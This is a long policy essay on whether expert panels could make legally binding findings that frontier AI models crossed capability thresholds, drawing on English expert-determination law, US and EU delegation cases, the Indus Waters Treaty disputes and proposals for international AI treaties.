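A disappointed party may sue the expert for damages even if the decision stands. Clyde & Co says that an expert who fails to use the required skill and care can face a negligence claim. English law protects arbitrators much more, making them liable for their decisions only if they act in bad faith. Construction adjudicators have similar protection.

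Damages can far exceed the expert's fee. ITS invoiced AIC £1,601.24 for its work on the petrol cargo. The High Court held that ITS had taken on responsibility to people who would foreseeably rely on its certificate, including the New York buyer, which had not hired it. An AI panel that published a finding might similarly face claims from customers or insurers who relied on it.

Liability gives experts a reason to be careful, and it can compensate people harmed by their mistakes. But it could also bias them toward finding that a model has not crossed a threshold, because they would have more to fear from a developer's lawsuit than from a victim's. A developer that lost $100 million because a panel wrongly found that its model had crossed the threshold would know whom to sue and could prove much of its loss. If the panel wrongly found that the model had not crossed it, a water company hit by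 a cyberattack might struggle to show that the panel owed it a duty, or that the attackers would have failed without the model.

Experts should be immune from liability for honest mistakes, including careless ones, but not for fraud, bad faith or deliberately concealing evidence that their finding was wrong. A panel member who worked carelessly could still lose her fee and her place on the list. The contract can stop the parties from suing the panel, but not outsiders, so the developer should also pay for insurance that covers the panel against outsiders' claims.

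## Can a government make private experts' decisions binding?

OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to let an expert panel decide whether OpenAI had built AGI. If a developer's model goes to a panel because the law requires it, the developer has not agreed to let the panel decide. It can still ask a court whether the experts had any authority over it, whether it had a fair chance to respond, and whether the finding was reasonable.

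Governments are free to hire private experts for advice, but legal problems arise when the experts' answer itself changes what a developer may do. Courts have dealt with this in other industries, including coal, railways, horseracing and scrap metal.

### Coal mines and trains

A 1935 American law let the producers of most of the country's coal agree with the miners on wages and working hours, and made the agreement binding on the rest of the industry. The Supreme Court struck the law down in *Carter v Carter Coal* (1936), objecting to giving such power to private people whose interests "may be and often are adverse" to those of others in the same business.

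Congress tried again with a law under which boards of coal producers only proposed minimum prices, and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1940 because the commission set the prices. A panel of neutral AI experts would be less objectionable than a group of coal producers, but its neutrality alone wouldn't give it public authority.

The Amtrak litigation involved a decision-maker much more like a binding panel. A 2008 law required Amtrak, the national passenger railway, to write performance standards for passenger trains with a federal agency. The standards affected the freight railways that own most of the track. If Amtrak and the agency couldn't agree, either could ask for an arbitrator, whose decision would be final.

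The freight railways sued. An appeals court ruled in 2013 that Amtrak was a private company and could not share the power to regulate. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2015 and treated Amtrak as part of the government, partly because the President appoints most of its board. The appeals court then objected that Amtrak had a commercial interest in the standards, and that the arbitrator could make final decisions without having been nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate. In 2018, the court removed the arbitrator from the law and let the rest stand, because without the arbitrator nobody could force the agency to accept standards it opposed.

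A binding AI panel would have the same problem as that arbitrator. If its members are private, they need a government official above them. If they are government officials whose decisions nobody can review, the Senate has to confirm them. Hiring the experts as civil servants wouldn't avoid this. In *United States v Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the patent office's technically trained judges could not issue decisions that no superior could review, and gave the office's Senate-confirmed director the power to review them. Congress could require Senate confirmation for every member of an AI panel, but that could take months and would make the choice of experts political.

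### The horseracing cases

In 2020, Congress gave a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was meant to supervise it, but had to approve any rule consistent with the law, even one it thought unwise. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's view. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down this part of the law in 2022. Congress then let the FTC change or cancel the Authority's rules, and according to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), all three appeals courts that have considered the amended system accept it.

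The Supreme Court ruled on a similar arrangement in *FCC v Consumers' Research* in June 2025. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes phone companies pay into a fund that subsidises affordable services. A private non-profit makes the quarterly projections that the FCC uses to calculate each company's share, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* reports that the court upheld the scheme by six votes to three because the FCC had kept all decision-making authority and used the non-profit only for non-binding advice. The court then sent the horseracing cases back to the appeals courts.

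Courts still disagree about enforcement. On 11 June, the Fifth Circuit held in *National Horsemen's Benevolent & Protective Association v. Black* (Duncan, 2026) that the Authority's enforcement powers are unconstitutional. The FTC can review a penalty from scratch, but Duncan reasoned that this review comes too late, because the Authority may already have searched someone's property and punished them. One veterinarian forgot two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. The Authority searched the trailer, fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months.

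The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, had upheld the same powers in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) quotes the court's chief judge saying the Authority "lacks the final say". The government agrees. Its *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a jockey who whips a horse too often. The Authority decides by watching a video of the race, and the FTC can watch the same video and decide afresh, so the Authority's decision is in effect only a recommendation.

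In August 2026, the Authority and the government each asked the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision, but the Court has not yet settled the disagreement. The Fifth Circuit put its ruling on hold, so the law still applies in Texas and Mississippi, but not in Louisiana, where a separate bar blocks it.

Both appeals courts would probably accept an AI panel whose finding had no effect until an official adopted it. They might well disagree about a panel that could restrict a developer immediately, with an official reviewing the restriction later.

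Congress should also write the official's powers into the law. In December 2025, the FTC approved a rule requiring the Authority to get the FTC's permission before issuing a subpoena or suing anyone. Duncan thought an agency couldn't fix the law with a rule, because Congress had given those powers to the Authority.

A panel is also easier to defend if it answers a narrow question. The Supreme Court was reassured that the telephone non-profit made no policy and was "just doing arithmetic". Counting how many systems a model has broken into is close to arithmetic, but choosing how much danger society should accept is policy. Conflict-of-interest rules also help. The Fifth Circuit rejected a complaint that the Authority let people regulate their competitors, partly because the law bars people with a financial interest in the horses from its board.

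The whipping example fits findings that a model can do something better than findings that it can't. If a model breaks into a server, an official can watch the recording or rerun the attack in an afternoon. If the panel finds that a model *can't* do this, the official has nothing to replay and must judge whether a month of testing was thorough enough. Review by an official is therefore least convincing for findings of "not crossed", which are the most likely to harm outsiders if wrong.

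### Scrap metal and short selling

A European court set a similar limit in a dispute about scrap metal. In the 1950s, the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, let two private bodies run a scheme to even out scrap prices. It told the Court of Justice that it adopted their figures without being able to add anything to them. An Italian steelmaker challenged its bill under the scheme, and the court annulled the bill in *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The court held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined tasks that it supervised closely, but not wide discretion over policy. The High Authority also could not exempt the private bodies from its own duties, such as the duty to give reasons.

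The court loosened this limit in 2014. A regulation had let an EU agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority, temporarily ban short selling, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The United Kingdom argued that this broke the *Meroni* rule. The court disagreed, because the regulation set precise conditions for a ban and judges could check whether the agency had met them. It also pointed out that EU legislators had created the agency, whereas the bodies in *Meroni* were private.

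The EU could therefore probably set up an agency of technical experts and let it make binding findings on a tightly defined threshold. The case for giving a private evaluation company this power would be much weaker, especially if the company had to interpret terms like "systemic risk".

The EU AI Act's scientific panel doesn't test these limits. Article 68 forbids its members to take instructions from anyone, but they only advise the Commission, which makes the decision. A developer could make a *Meroni* argument if the Commission started adopting every panel alert automatically, as the High Authority did with the scrap figures.

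### What would a court check?

Suppose a panel finds that a model is over a threshold, an official adopts the finding, and the developer sues. If the panel had been working under a contract, its finding would normally stand even if it was wrong, as long as the panel had answered the question it was asked. A court would examine the official's decision more closely than that.

A court reviewing the decision would first look at the reasons given for it. An expert appointed under a contract may be allowed to give none, but American agencies have to explain how the facts led to their decision, and the EU treaties also require reasons. If an official simply endorses the panel's report, any gaps in the panel's reasoning become gaps in the official's. The developer would normally be entitled to know the main evidence and respond to it before the decision, though secret tests make this harder.

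Judges would also decide what the law means. Under *Loper Bright v Raimondo* (2024), American courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, and the EU's courts have final authority to interpret EU law. The parties to a contract can let the experts decide what "without human intervention" means, but if the same words were in a statute, a judge could reject the reading that both the panel and the official had used.

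Courts are more cautious about overturning technical findings. The US Supreme Court said in 1983 that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Predicting what a model could do with next year's tools is a good example. But the agency must have considered the important evidence.

EU judges look for a "manifest error of assessment", which is easier to prove than manifest error under a contract, despite the similar name. In *Commission v Tetra Laval*, a 2005 merger case, the Court of Justice said that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it supports the conclusion. The West Ham expert's decision stood because his reading was at least arguable, but a Commission designation that ignored half the test logs could fail even if its conclusion was plausible.

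A developer that wins in court usually gets a new decision, not a ruling that its model is safe. Both American and EU courts can leave a flawed decision in force while the official corrects it. An American court would currently have little to review under Executive Order 14409, because a designation imposes no duties.

### Four legal designs

| Design | Who decides in practice | Chance of surviving a challenge |
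|---|---|---|
| Experts advise and an official decides | The official | Very good in both systems |
| The official must adopt the finding or publish reasons for refusing | The official, under pressure from the experts | Good in both |
| The finding takes effect unless an official overrules it in time | Usually the experts | Uncertain in the US, weaker in the EU |
| Developers accept the experts' decision as a condition of a contract or licence | The experts | Good for a freely chosen contract, doubtful for a compulsory licence |

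The EU panel is advisory, as would be the outside assessors that the Federation of American Scientists proposed for the NSA's benchmark. The advisory design is legally the safest, but an official can ignore the experts without saying why, unless another rule requires an explanation.

**Adopt or explain.** American air pollution law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to explain any important difference between a limit it proposes and its scientific committee's advice. In 2006, the agency kept the annual limit for fine particles at 15 micrograms per cubic metre, although the committee had recommended 13 or 14. A court sent the limit back in 2009 because the agency hadn't adequately explained why it was strict enough, and the agency lowered it to 12 in 2012. The experts' advice clearly mattered, but a six-year delay would be far too long for a decision about an AI model.

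In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), an EU court let the EU ban an antibiotic in animal feed against its scientific committee's advice. But the court held that an institution that rejects such advice must give reasons of at least the same scientific quality. Under that standard, a Commission official couldn't reject a detailed expert report on a model's hacking ability just by citing innovation.

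Treating an agency's silence as approval comes closest to making private experts' findings binding, because a busy official will often let the deadline pass. The telephone scheme offers some support for this approach. Under the FCC's rules, the scheme's quarterly projections and charges count as approved if the agency does nothing for 14 days, and the Supreme Court still upheld the scheme. However, the FCC had written that rule itself, and the figures had no effect before the deadline. An AI panel's finding should likewise have no effect until the deadline passes.

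In the EU, requiring a quick answer would be safer than treating silence as approval, which would look too much like the High Authority's treatment of the scrap figures. When an EU agency decides how to deal with a failing bank, the Commission has 24 hours to endorse the plan or object. In 2017 it endorsed the plan for Spain's Banco Popular the same day it received it, and the Court of Justice held in 2024 that the plan had no binding effect until the Commission endorsed it. An official could decide on an AI finding almost as quickly if their staff had watched the tests from the start.

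A government that buys AI can, like any customer, refuse to buy from developers that reject an expert panel. The panel's decision would then bind the developers that wanted the contract, much as it binds companies that agree to expert determination between themselves, but it would not bind other developers. American agencies would also need Congress's help, because a 1996 law forbids them to make anyone accept arbitration as a condition of a contract or benefit. A developer could argue that binding expert determination counts as arbitration.

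Consent means much less if a developer can't operate without a licence. People in horseracing have to accept the Authority's rules to take part, but the Fifth Circuit still let them challenge its powers. According to FBT Gibbons, courts have not yet decided whether participants' agreement to the Authority's procedures is voluntary.

The most promising law would require an official, within 14 days, to adopt the panel's finding or publish technical reasons for refusing. The law itself could impose a standstill that starts when the developer's own tests reach a set score and lasts until the official decides. The panel would then restrict nobody, which avoids the problem in the horseracing cases, and the developer couldn't proceed just because the official failed to act.

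Court review would still favour developers, because a developer can challenge a finding that its model is over the threshold. If the official rejects such a finding and the model goes on sale, a hospital that fears an attack would struggle to sue. American courts normally require a concrete injury, and EU courts require that the decision affect an outsider directly and individually. The published reasons would at least let legislators and the press see that the official had overruled the experts, and why.

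## Has expert determination worked between states?

A law can require a developer to accept an official finding, but no country's legislature can require another country to do so. An expert's decision binds states, as it does companies, only if both sides agreed in advance that it would. In the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, India and Pakistan agreed to be bound by a neutral expert's decisions on engineering disagreements.

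The Indus Waters Treaty gives India the use of three eastern rivers and gives Pakistan three western ones, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab. The western rivers flow through Indian-held territory before they reach Pakistan, and India may build hydroelectric plants there within strict design limits. One limit covers "pondage", the water a plant may store to generate power when people need it. Pakistan wants the reservoirs to be small because India could use larger ones to withhold water from fields downstream.

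### Which questions go to the engineer?

According to the World Bank, a commission with one member from each country handles "questions", a neutral expert resolves "differences", and a Court of Arbitration hears "disputes". An annex to the treaty lists 23 kinds of difference that an expert can decide, such as whether a plant's design meets the treaty's criteria. Either country's commissioner can send one of these to an expert without the other's consent. Matters outside the list go to the court, as does anything the expert thinks the court should hear.

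The expert has to be a highly qualified engineer. If the two governments can't agree on an expert, or on someone else to choose one, the World Bank appoints one after consulting both. The bank pays the expert from trust funds to which both countries contributed, according to The Express Tribune, so neither can stop the work by withholding a fee.

English courts decide for themselves what a contractual expert's remit covers, but the treaty lets the expert decide whether a difference is on the list. A decision within the expert's competence is final for both governments and for any later Court of Arbitration, but only on the particular matter decided.

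### Baglihar: six answers in 25 months

In January 2005, after years of failed talks, Pakistan asked for an expert to settle the dispute over Baglihar, a 450-megawatt plant that India was building on the Chenab. In May, the World Bank appointed Raymond Lafitte, a Swiss civil engineer. He held five rounds of talks with the two sides and visited the site with them, Water Power Magazine reports. According to Dawn, he showed their experts a draft in November 2006, giving them a chance to find mistakes before the decision became final on 12 February 2007.

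| Design point | Pakistan's position | India's design | Lafitte's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest flood the dam must withstand | 14,900 cubic metres a second | 16,500 | 16,500 |
| Gates on the spillway | Not needed at this site | Gated | Gates allowed |
| Level of the spillway outlets | Should be higher | Low outlets | Allowed, for sediment and flood control |
| Top of the dam | Too high | 844.5 metres above sea level | 843 metres |
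| Pondage | 6.22 million cubic metres | 37.5 million | 32.56 million |
| Turbine intakes | Should be higher | 818 metres | 821 metres |

The result was less even than the count in Kashmir Life's *Baglihar*, which gives three decisions to each country. Pondage counts as a win for Pakistan, but Lafitte moved only about 16% of the way from India's figure to Pakistan's. India also won the argument about spillway gates, where Lafitte relied on modern practice. Business Recorder's *Baglihar Dam and Hydroelectric Project* reports his observation that 89% of such spillways worldwide have gates.

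Officials in Delhi were at first unsure how to react, according to DNA's *Dam stays, but not so high, rules World Bank expert*. They soon presented the result as a success. A US diplomatic cable published by Dawn quotes India's statement that the changes "all arise from calculations" and not from any conflict with the treaty's basic principles. Both governments accepted the decision, and India opened the plant in 2008.

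This was an achievement for two countries that had fought several wars, but it didn't severely test whether they would comply. India had to lower the dam by a metre and a half, raise some intakes and give up 13% of its planned pondage. Nobody knows whether it would have complied if Lafitte had accepted Pakistan's pondage figure of 6.22 million cubic metres, which would have ruined the project's economics.

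Pakistan tolerated the dam but rejected Lafitte's reading of the treaty. According to slides from a later Permanent Court of Arbitration hearing, Pakistan's commissioner refused in March 2013 to treat that reading as valid. The main issue was flushing, which means lowering a reservoir a long way to wash out sediment. Lafitte's approach allowed this at Baglihar, but Pakistan feared that outlets low enough for flushing would also let India control the river's flow.

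By then Pakistan had taken a dispute over another Indian plant, Kishenganga, to a seven-member Court of Arbitration set up in 2010. The court let India divert water for the plant, but ruled in 2013 that India could not flush new plants in this way except in an unforeseen emergency. Lafitte's decision still bound both countries at Baglihar. An AI agreement would similarly have to specify whether a panel's interpretation of "autonomous" applies only to the model it examined or to every later model.

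### Two forums for the same dams

The countries also disagreed about other features of Kishenganga's design, and about Ratle, a larger plant on the Chenab. In 2016, Pakistan asked for a Court of Arbitration and India asked for a neutral expert. The World Bank, which had a role in appointing both, paused the requests that December in the hope that the governments would agree on one. They never did, and India opened Kishenganga in 2018 before anyone had decided whether the disputed design was legal. In October 2022, the bank appointed Michel Lino, a French dam engineer, as the expert and Sean Murphy, an American law professor, as the court's chairman.

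India considers the court illegal. *Indus Waters Treaty* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026) argues for this view. Either commissioner can send a difference to an expert, but the treaty has no provision for one commissioner alone to declare it a dispute. On this reading, Pakistan could go to the court only if India's commissioner agreed or the expert recommended it. The court rejected India's objections in July 2023 and went ahead without India.

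Lino then had to decide whether he could hear the case. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Neutral Expert Issues Decision on Certain Issues Pertaining to his Competence* (2025), Pakistan argued that the questions were largely legal ones for the court, or that Lino should at least wait for the court's first rulings. (The Permanent Court of Arbitration, an organisation in The Hague, administers both cases and is separate from the Court of Arbitration that decides one of them.) On 7 January 2025, Lino ruled that the questions were on the expert's list because they concerned whether the designs met the treaty's criteria. They raised some points of interpretation, but not enough to take them off the list. He also saw no need to wait for the court.

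That ruling came 27 months after his appointment. Lafitte's whole case had taken 25 months from Pakistan's request to the final decision.

Both forums have worked on pondage. In May 2026, the court ruled that India must calculate it from a "realistic, well-founded, and defensible projection" of how a plant will operate, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026). Lino still has to decide whether the two plants stay within the limit. It makes sense for lawyers to settle the method and an engineer to do the calculation, but India rejects the court. India can object that an illegal body influenced Lino if he follows the ruling, and Pakistan can object that he ignored a binding ruling if he doesn't. An AI agreement could avoid most of this conflict by naming one body to interpret the threshold and requiring it to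 finish before the tests begin.

### Sharing secrets with a rival

India had been willing to argue its case before Lino, but in 2023 it refused to hand over more information, or to let Pakistani representatives join a site visit, until Pakistan signed a separate confidentiality agreement. Lino's full decision, published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration, records how he dealt with the refusal.

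He said that the confidentiality rules both countries had discussed were sufficient, and that he would pass anything India sent him to Pakistan's representatives. He also warned that not following his instructions could affect how he evaluated the evidence. India began supplying data on 30 November. In June 2024, delegations of up to ten people from each country toured the plants together.

The warning seems to have helped, though India also wanted the case to continue because it preferred Lino to the court. Pakistan made a useful concession too, promising not to ask for permission to disclose material from the visit until Lino had ruled on his competence. AI experts could use these methods for test records. But leaks are a greater risk with AI, because a rival that copies a model's weights has the model, while it can do little with drawings of a dam.

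### Who can stop the concrete?

Construction at Ratle continued during the case. Pakistan asked Lino to obtain a promise that India would not raise the spillway's concrete to a certain level until 30 days after his second site visit. He refused on 11 April 2025 because the treaty gave him power over the procedure but not over the building work. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings* (2026) reports his warning that India might finish the spillway and intakes before his decision and then have to modify them. He did not press the point, because India had assured him that it knew a final decision would be binding.

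Eleven days later, attackers killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist destination in Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any role. India then announced that it would hold the treaty "in abeyance" and asked Lino to suspend the case, which India had started. He refused on 17 June, reasoning that a suspension would let one party decide when the proceedings stopped and resumed. India withdrew. That November, Lino held a week of meetings in Vienna with only Pakistan present. He questioned Pakistan about India's case as well as its own, and sent India the transcript. India may return at any time.

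Pakistan also asked Lino to decide some of Ratle's design features first, before India built them. He declined in December 2025, saying that the features depend on one another and that saving a few months would not justify the risk of overlooking something. His caution is understandable, but it shows how a thorough expert can answer too late. In 2026 he held another meeting and arranged a computer modelling exercise. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *PCA Press Release* (2026) announced the exercise and another revised timetable.

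Pakistan therefore asked the court for a standstill. On 31 August 2026, the court unanimously ruled that the treaty remained in force. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) summarises its reasons. The treaty ends only if both countries agree, and sovereignty does not entitle a state to suspend a treaty on its own. Even if India's allegation of terrorism were true, the terrorism would not be a material breach of a treaty about water.

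The court also barred India from pouring concrete above specified levels for Ratle's dam wall and power intake until 90 days after Lino's decision. *Hague arbitration panel says India must honor water-sharing treaty with Pakistan* (Ahmed and Saaliq, 2026) reported that the decision was due in July 2027. That is nearly 11 years after India asked for an expert.

India replied that the court's pronouncements would have "no effect" on its projects, according to The Straits Times' *India must uphold water-sharing treaty with Pakistan, international court says* (2026). The expert India asked for had no power to pause construction, and India had never recognised the court that had this power. A capability panel should have the power to impose a standstill itself, or the agreement should start one automatically.

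*India-Pakistan Water Row* (Vatsa, 2026) reports that suspending the Indus Waters Treaty has given India more room for work on the western rivers, but that engineering limits still put large-scale storage or diversion years away. By contrast, a country that left an AI agreement could start a banned training run as soon as it had the chips.

### Who would decide under an AI treaty?

Proposals for international AI agreements give the decision to quite different people, partly because they ask different questions.

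| Proposal | Main question | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025) | Did a training run exceed a compute limit? | An international body with inspectors |
| Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) | Are a model's risks acceptable? | A network of AI safety institutes |
| Trager and colleagues (2023) | Does a country regulate AI to the agreed standard? | An International AI Organization |
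| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) | Is a rival close to a dangerous lead? | Each state for itself |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a tenth of the EU's compute threshold, and monitor smaller ones down to 10<sup>22</sup>. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what they were being used for. They would mostly compare a quantity with a limit, as the engineers at Baglihar did.

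MIRI's draft agreement would still require some judgment. Besides limiting compute, it would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, and honest experts could disagree about whether a paper on more efficient training does that. MIRI accepts that new development methods could weaken the compute limit, and that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten's proposal for a conditional AI safety treaty comes closest to expert determination. Passing a compute threshold would trigger audits of the model, its security and the company's governance. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The institutes have relevant expertise, but most belong to governments, and deciding whether a risk is unacceptable is a policy judgment. An American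 institute that paused a Chinese model would have a hard time convincing Beijing that it had acted as a neutral technical expert.

Robert Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify countries rather than inspect individual models. Members would refuse imports whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. In aviation, an international body similarly audits how well governments oversee their airlines. Certification protects secrets well, but it can't establish that a particular model is below a threshold.

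Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a world in which no state has to accept a foreign expert's finding. Each power watches its rivals and deters dangerous bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage them. But a state could launch a cyberattack on a data centre because of bad intelligence, and that mistake would be much harder to correct than an error in a report.

Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 agreed on red lines for AI, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. They called for international institutions but did not settle who would decide whether a system had crossed a line.

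Finding neutral experts would be harder for frontier AI than it was for dams. India and Pakistan could get a Swiss or French engineer because many countries build dams. Most people with experience of frontier models work in the United States or China, often for the companies whose models a panel would examine.

The Indus treaty's court uses another formula, in which each country chooses two members and three more are neutral. If the national members always back their own side, the neutral members decide. But India left its two seats empty. In a full court of seven, Pakistan's two appointees would need two of the three neutral members for a majority, but in the present court of five they need only one. The August ruling was unanimous, so the empty seats did not change the result, but they give a losing government something to complain about. An AI treaty could let an outside body fill empty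 seats with people from third countries.

**Inspecting a secret model** is harder still. In the 1990s, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on a similar problem, developing equipment to check that a sealed container held weapons plutonium. The equipment measured the contents but displayed only a red or green light, so that inspectors would not learn the warhead's design. The governments never put it into regular use.

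A sealed AI test could work similarly. Each side would contribute tasks, the host country would run its model on an isolated computer that both sides had inspected, and the experts would receive only the score. A low score would prove even less than usual, because the experts could not fine-tune the model or read its reasoning, and the host might have supplied a weaker one. A finding of "below the threshold" becomes less reliable as a state hides more, which is a strong argument for MIRI's choice to measure compute instead of capability.

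### Would a state accept the answer?

Sceptics think that governments will never let outsiders make binding findings about military technology. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) gives the best explanation. An agreement needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but the same inspection can reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in war. If no level of inspection can catch cheating without revealing too much, the states will prefer to arm. AI seems especially prone to this problem because, to show that a model can't break into hardened systems, a government might have to show its rival how the model attacks and which systems it can already enter.

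Existing arms control partly supports the sceptics. States have accepted foreign inspectors many times, but they have usually kept the final judgment for themselves. The IAEA's inspectors, for example, report what they find, but a board of 35 governments decides whether a country has broken its safeguards agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but no government did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

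Mauricio Baker argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification was. That would require substantial preparation, above all developing ways to check AI chips without exposing what a country is computing. Such methods would suit limits on training, but they would help much less with capability thresholds, because the capability to be measured is itself what the state wants to keep secret.

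The rivers covered by the treaty supply most of Pakistan's farms, so they are also a matter of national security. India and Pakistan, though hostile, still let a Swiss engineer settle how much water the Baglihar dam on one of those rivers could hold. They had agreed on the rules 45 years earlier, the question had a numerical answer, and each side expected to need the procedure again. The United States and China could begin with a similarly limited question, such as whether a training run exceeded a declared size, before trusting experts to judge something like whether a model is "dangerous".

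Sceptics can answer that India stopped cooperating once relations collapsed over an attack unrelated to pondage. No treaty wording can prevent that, so an AI treaty would need consequences that don't depend on the losing state's cooperation. If experts found that a country's model had crossed a threshold and its government ignored them, other members could still restrict chip exports, refuse its AI products and warn their own hospitals and power companies. Pakistan, downstream of the Ratle dam, has no comparable remedy because only India can halt construction.
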